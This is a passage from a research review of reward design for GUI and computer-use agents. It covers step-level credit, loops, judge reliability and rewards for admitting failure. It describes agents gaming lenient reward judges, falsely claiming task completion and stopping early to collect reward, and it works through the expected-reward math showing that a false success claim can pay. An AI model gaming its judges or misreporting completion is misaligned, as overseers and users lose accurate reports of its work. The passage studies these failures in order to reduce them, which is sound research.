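The attempt-level reward and the penalty on individual actions both targeted loops, but the penalty worked far better. This is strong evidence that credit assignment matters. The agent trained with the penalty also looped less when given a complete history, in 13.7% of tasks compared with 29.0% for the untrained agent.

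Feedback on individual actions isn't enough if every attempt in a group gets the same score. With the exact-match reward, only 2.7% of groups contained anything to learn from. More varied sampling raised that share to 20.5% and lowered the loop rate to 32.7%.

Penalising loops is harder on a graphical interface, where developers usually need a model to judge whether a click was useful.

### Rewarding steps on a real screen

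Shang and colleagues built such a judge for OSWorld. It divides a finished attempt into subgoals, then gives each action a score for whether it worked and whether it helped. A completed, efficient action scores 0.8, and a completed but redundant one scores 0.2. The judge multiplies this by a score for the whole subgoal. After standardising the results across all steps in the group, the researchers add half of each step's value to the ordinary advantage:

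$$A_{i,t} = A_i + 0.5\,A^{\text{step}}_{i,t}$$

Suppose that in the browser example the useful steps score one standard deviation above average and the looped steps score one below. In the successful attempts, the useful steps have an advantage of $1.73 + 0.5 = 2.23$, and the looped steps have $1.73 - 0.5 = 1.23$. Training still reinforces the loop, but less strongly. The looped steps would have to score almost 3.5 standard deviations below average for training to discourage them in a successful attempt.

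The researchers trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks in three OSWorld applications. The table shows average success over three runs.

| Training | Chrome | Impress | Calc | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.2% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| Final reward only | 37.0% | 41.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| Final reward and step scores | 43.4% | 43.3% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

The final reward alone produced about two thirds of the total gain, so a sparse reward can teach an agent a lot. Step scores added another 4.1 points.

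*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent effects from step scores. The SeekJudge model grades a whole attempt and each of its steps. The standard version of training adds the average step score to the attempt's reward, so an attempt with many useless steps gets a lower reward, but all its steps still share one advantage. Another version gives each step its own reward. The table shows success on test tasks in Impress, the LibreOffice presentation program.

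| Reward used to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Test success |
| --- | --- |
| OSWorld's evaluator, pass or fail | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded score | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, graded score and average step score | 38.8% |
| SeekJudge, graded score and a separate reward for each step | 40.3% |

The 5.5-point gain came from replacing OSWorld's evaluator with SeekJudge's pass-or-fail verdict, not from step-level feedback. In other tests, separate step rewards also lost their advantage over the average. On operating-system tasks, they lowered UI-TARS's score by 10 points but raised Qwen3-VL-8B's by 10.3. Across three kinds of task, they lowered UI-TARS's average by 3.4 points and changed Qwen's by less than 0.3. Wan and colleagues conclude that separate step rewards give no consistent gain.

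A harness can also compare steps without a judge. *ClawGUI* (2026) describes GiGPO, a method that groups the steps agents took from the same screen and compares the rewards that followed. Later rewards count for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 5%, a click that leads to success five steps later is worth $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, while a click on the same screen that first leads into a 20-step loop is worth $0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$. Agents trained with GiGPO completed 17.1% of phone tasks, compared with 14.5% for those trained with ordinary GRPO.

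Partial credit at the end of an attempt is a simpler option. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), removing credit for completed checklist items lowered the average score across web, computer-use and other agent benchmarks from 53.4 to 51.2.

He et al. let the agent propose several actions at each step and had a model judge which ones would advance the task. Their 4-billion-parameter web agent solved 42.4% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 34.7% when the reward required matching an action from a successful attempt and 29.7% after imitation. Much of the gain may come from more training data, because the judge could also score steps from failed attempts. When every method used the same steps from successful attempts, the judge's advantage over action matching shrank to about two points.

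The researchers also removed attempts that never finished, partly because agents stuck on one page produce many repetitive steps. This gave the agent fewer chances to learn how to escape a loop.

The success rates in these screen-based studies don't show whether loops or false claims became rarer. Most of the direct evidence that step-level rewards reduce loops comes from Chen and colleagues' text agent. The trained screen agents were also small, and most had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

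### Judges that are wrong or easy to game

A step-level reward depends on accurate judgments of each step. On a benchmark of 5,634 steps labelled by people, the judge built by Shang and colleagues found 57.2% of the mistaken steps, and fewer than a third of the steps it marked as mistakes were actually wrong. Training on these wrongly marked steps could discourage correct actions.

He and colleagues found that a reward judge can be useful even when it is too lenient. Qwen3-VL-4B gave an average reward above 0.7 and GPT-5-mini gave about 0.5, yet agents trained with them reached nearly identical success rates, 36.6% and 36.8%. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a judge that is slightly too lenient about everything makes little difference. But this does not help when the judge overrates a particular kind of bad action, because the agent can learn to take that action more often.

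Wan and colleagues measured this kind of gaming by scoring the same training attempts with both the reward judge and OSWorld's evaluator. With CUAJudge as the reward judge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points on the judge's scores but only 5.1 on the evaluator's. With SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. CUAJudge gives a single verdict on the whole attempt, so a sparse reward can be gamed too. Errors in the evaluator would have to be very large to explain CUAJudge's 25-point gap.

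Fixed rules are harder to fool, but they can penalize correct work. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026) describes an agent that deleted an alarm in seven of its attempts, six times through the alarm's edit menu and once with a long press. When the reward depended on the result, all seven successes had an advantage of +0.354. When the reward accepted only the long press, the other six counted as failures, and their advantage would be −0.354 if the group contained eight attempts. Across 465 tests, training with the narrow reward raised success only from 38.7% to 41.1%, while accepting any valid solution raised it to 51.6%.

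The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in which sparse rewards make learning harder, but very dense ones encourage agents to game them. *MobileGUI-RL* (2025) gives all the steps in an attempt the same advantage to avoid misleading feedback on individual steps.

### When claiming success is the better bet

Sparse rewards could encourage false completion in a different way, which doesn't depend on credit assignment. As an illustration, suppose that DONE earns 1 only when the task is complete and FAIL earns 1 only when it is impossible. If the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that the task is complete and $q$ that it is impossible, DONE has an expected reward of $p$ and FAIL has an expected reward of $q$. Claiming success is the better bet whenever

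$$p > q$$

In the OSWorld set that Kumar and colleagues used, 27 of 361 tasks (7.5%) are impossible. An agent with no other evidence about whether its task is possible maximizes its expected reward by claiming success even if it is 90% sure it has failed, because the 10% chance that it succeeded is still higher than the 7.5% chance that the task is impossible.

A task is more likely to be impossible if the agent gets stuck on it. If an agent got stuck on all 27 impossible tasks and a fifth of the other 334, about 29% of the tasks it got stuck on would be impossible. When stuck, it should then claim success only if it thought the claim had a better than 29% chance of being right.

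Checking first whether tasks are feasible has the opposite effect. After this check in Kumar and colleagues' pipeline, only seven of the remaining 341 tasks were impossible, so under this reward a claim would be worthwhile if it had a better than 2% chance of being right. This calculation shows what the reward would encourage, but not that the pipeline's model had learned from such a reward.

An agent trained only on the final result has no incentive to admit that it failed a task that was possible, because an admission always earns zero, while a claim of success is sometimes right and earns a reward. This would be true even if the agent could end a task with the status "failed", as Qwen-UI-Agent can.

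### Stopping with steps to spare

This incentive explains why an agent might claim success when it has nothing left to try, but not why it would do so after ten steps of a 100-step budget. If extra steps carry no penalty, the agent should first use them to check and correct its work. It may wrongly believe the task is complete. Otherwise, something else in its training must favour stopping early.

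One possible cause is a penalty for long attempts. If success earns a reward of 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, another ten steps are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Developers may add such a penalty to make agents faster, but it can also discourage useful checks.

Agents can also learn to stop too early from the examples they imitate. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent on 3,128 short recordings, most of which showed a single skill, such as setting a filter. Its success on single-skill tasks rose by 24.9 points, but it tended to stop too early on whole tasks. Removing the final "done" steps from the training data ended the early stopping but did not raise the success rate, so the agent still lacked the ability to complete whole tasks.

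Sometimes a flawed reward makes stopping the easiest way to earn points. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), agents learned to navigate between screens with limited feedback. One agent began choosing "complete" too early, and its attempts became much shorter while its reward rose quickly. A reward given only for finished tasks should not have risen this way, so the training set-up probably credited some unfinished attempts. The researchers dealt with the problem by training mostly on clicks.

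*Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) tested separate penalties for stopping and repeating. A model had to move a cursor to a named element and stop there. Without a penalty for stopping in the wrong place, it learned to stop after one move, and the share of further cursor movements on a difficult test fell from 9.4% to 0.1%. Without a penalty for returning to the same position, that share rose to 16.6%. The task is much simpler than using a computer, but the results show that targeted penalties can change both behaviours.

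### Paying for an admission of failure

Developers could reward honest reports of failure directly. Suppose that a correct report that the task is unfinished earns 0.2. An agent with a probability $p$ of having completed the task should then claim success only if

$$p > 0.2\,(1 - p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The agent would still have a reason to try, because success earns 1 and it can collect the 0.2 after a failed attempt. But if long attempts were penalized, giving up at once could be better on hard tasks.

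*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) tested rewards for admitting failure on coding tasks. They could increase these reports, or bring them back after they had become rare, but only if the model still produced some during training. If a model admits failure in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight contains at least one admission only

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 8\%$$

of the time. If it never admits failure, there is nothing to reward. The researchers also tested a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour when it fails. This can preserve the habit of admitting failure without a separate reward for it.

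Adding such a reward at the end of training could therefore be too late. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check before training whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it cannot support, and a training schedule intended to prevent this. The experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, coding and school mathematics. The researchers have not tested the method on larger models or open-ended tasks.
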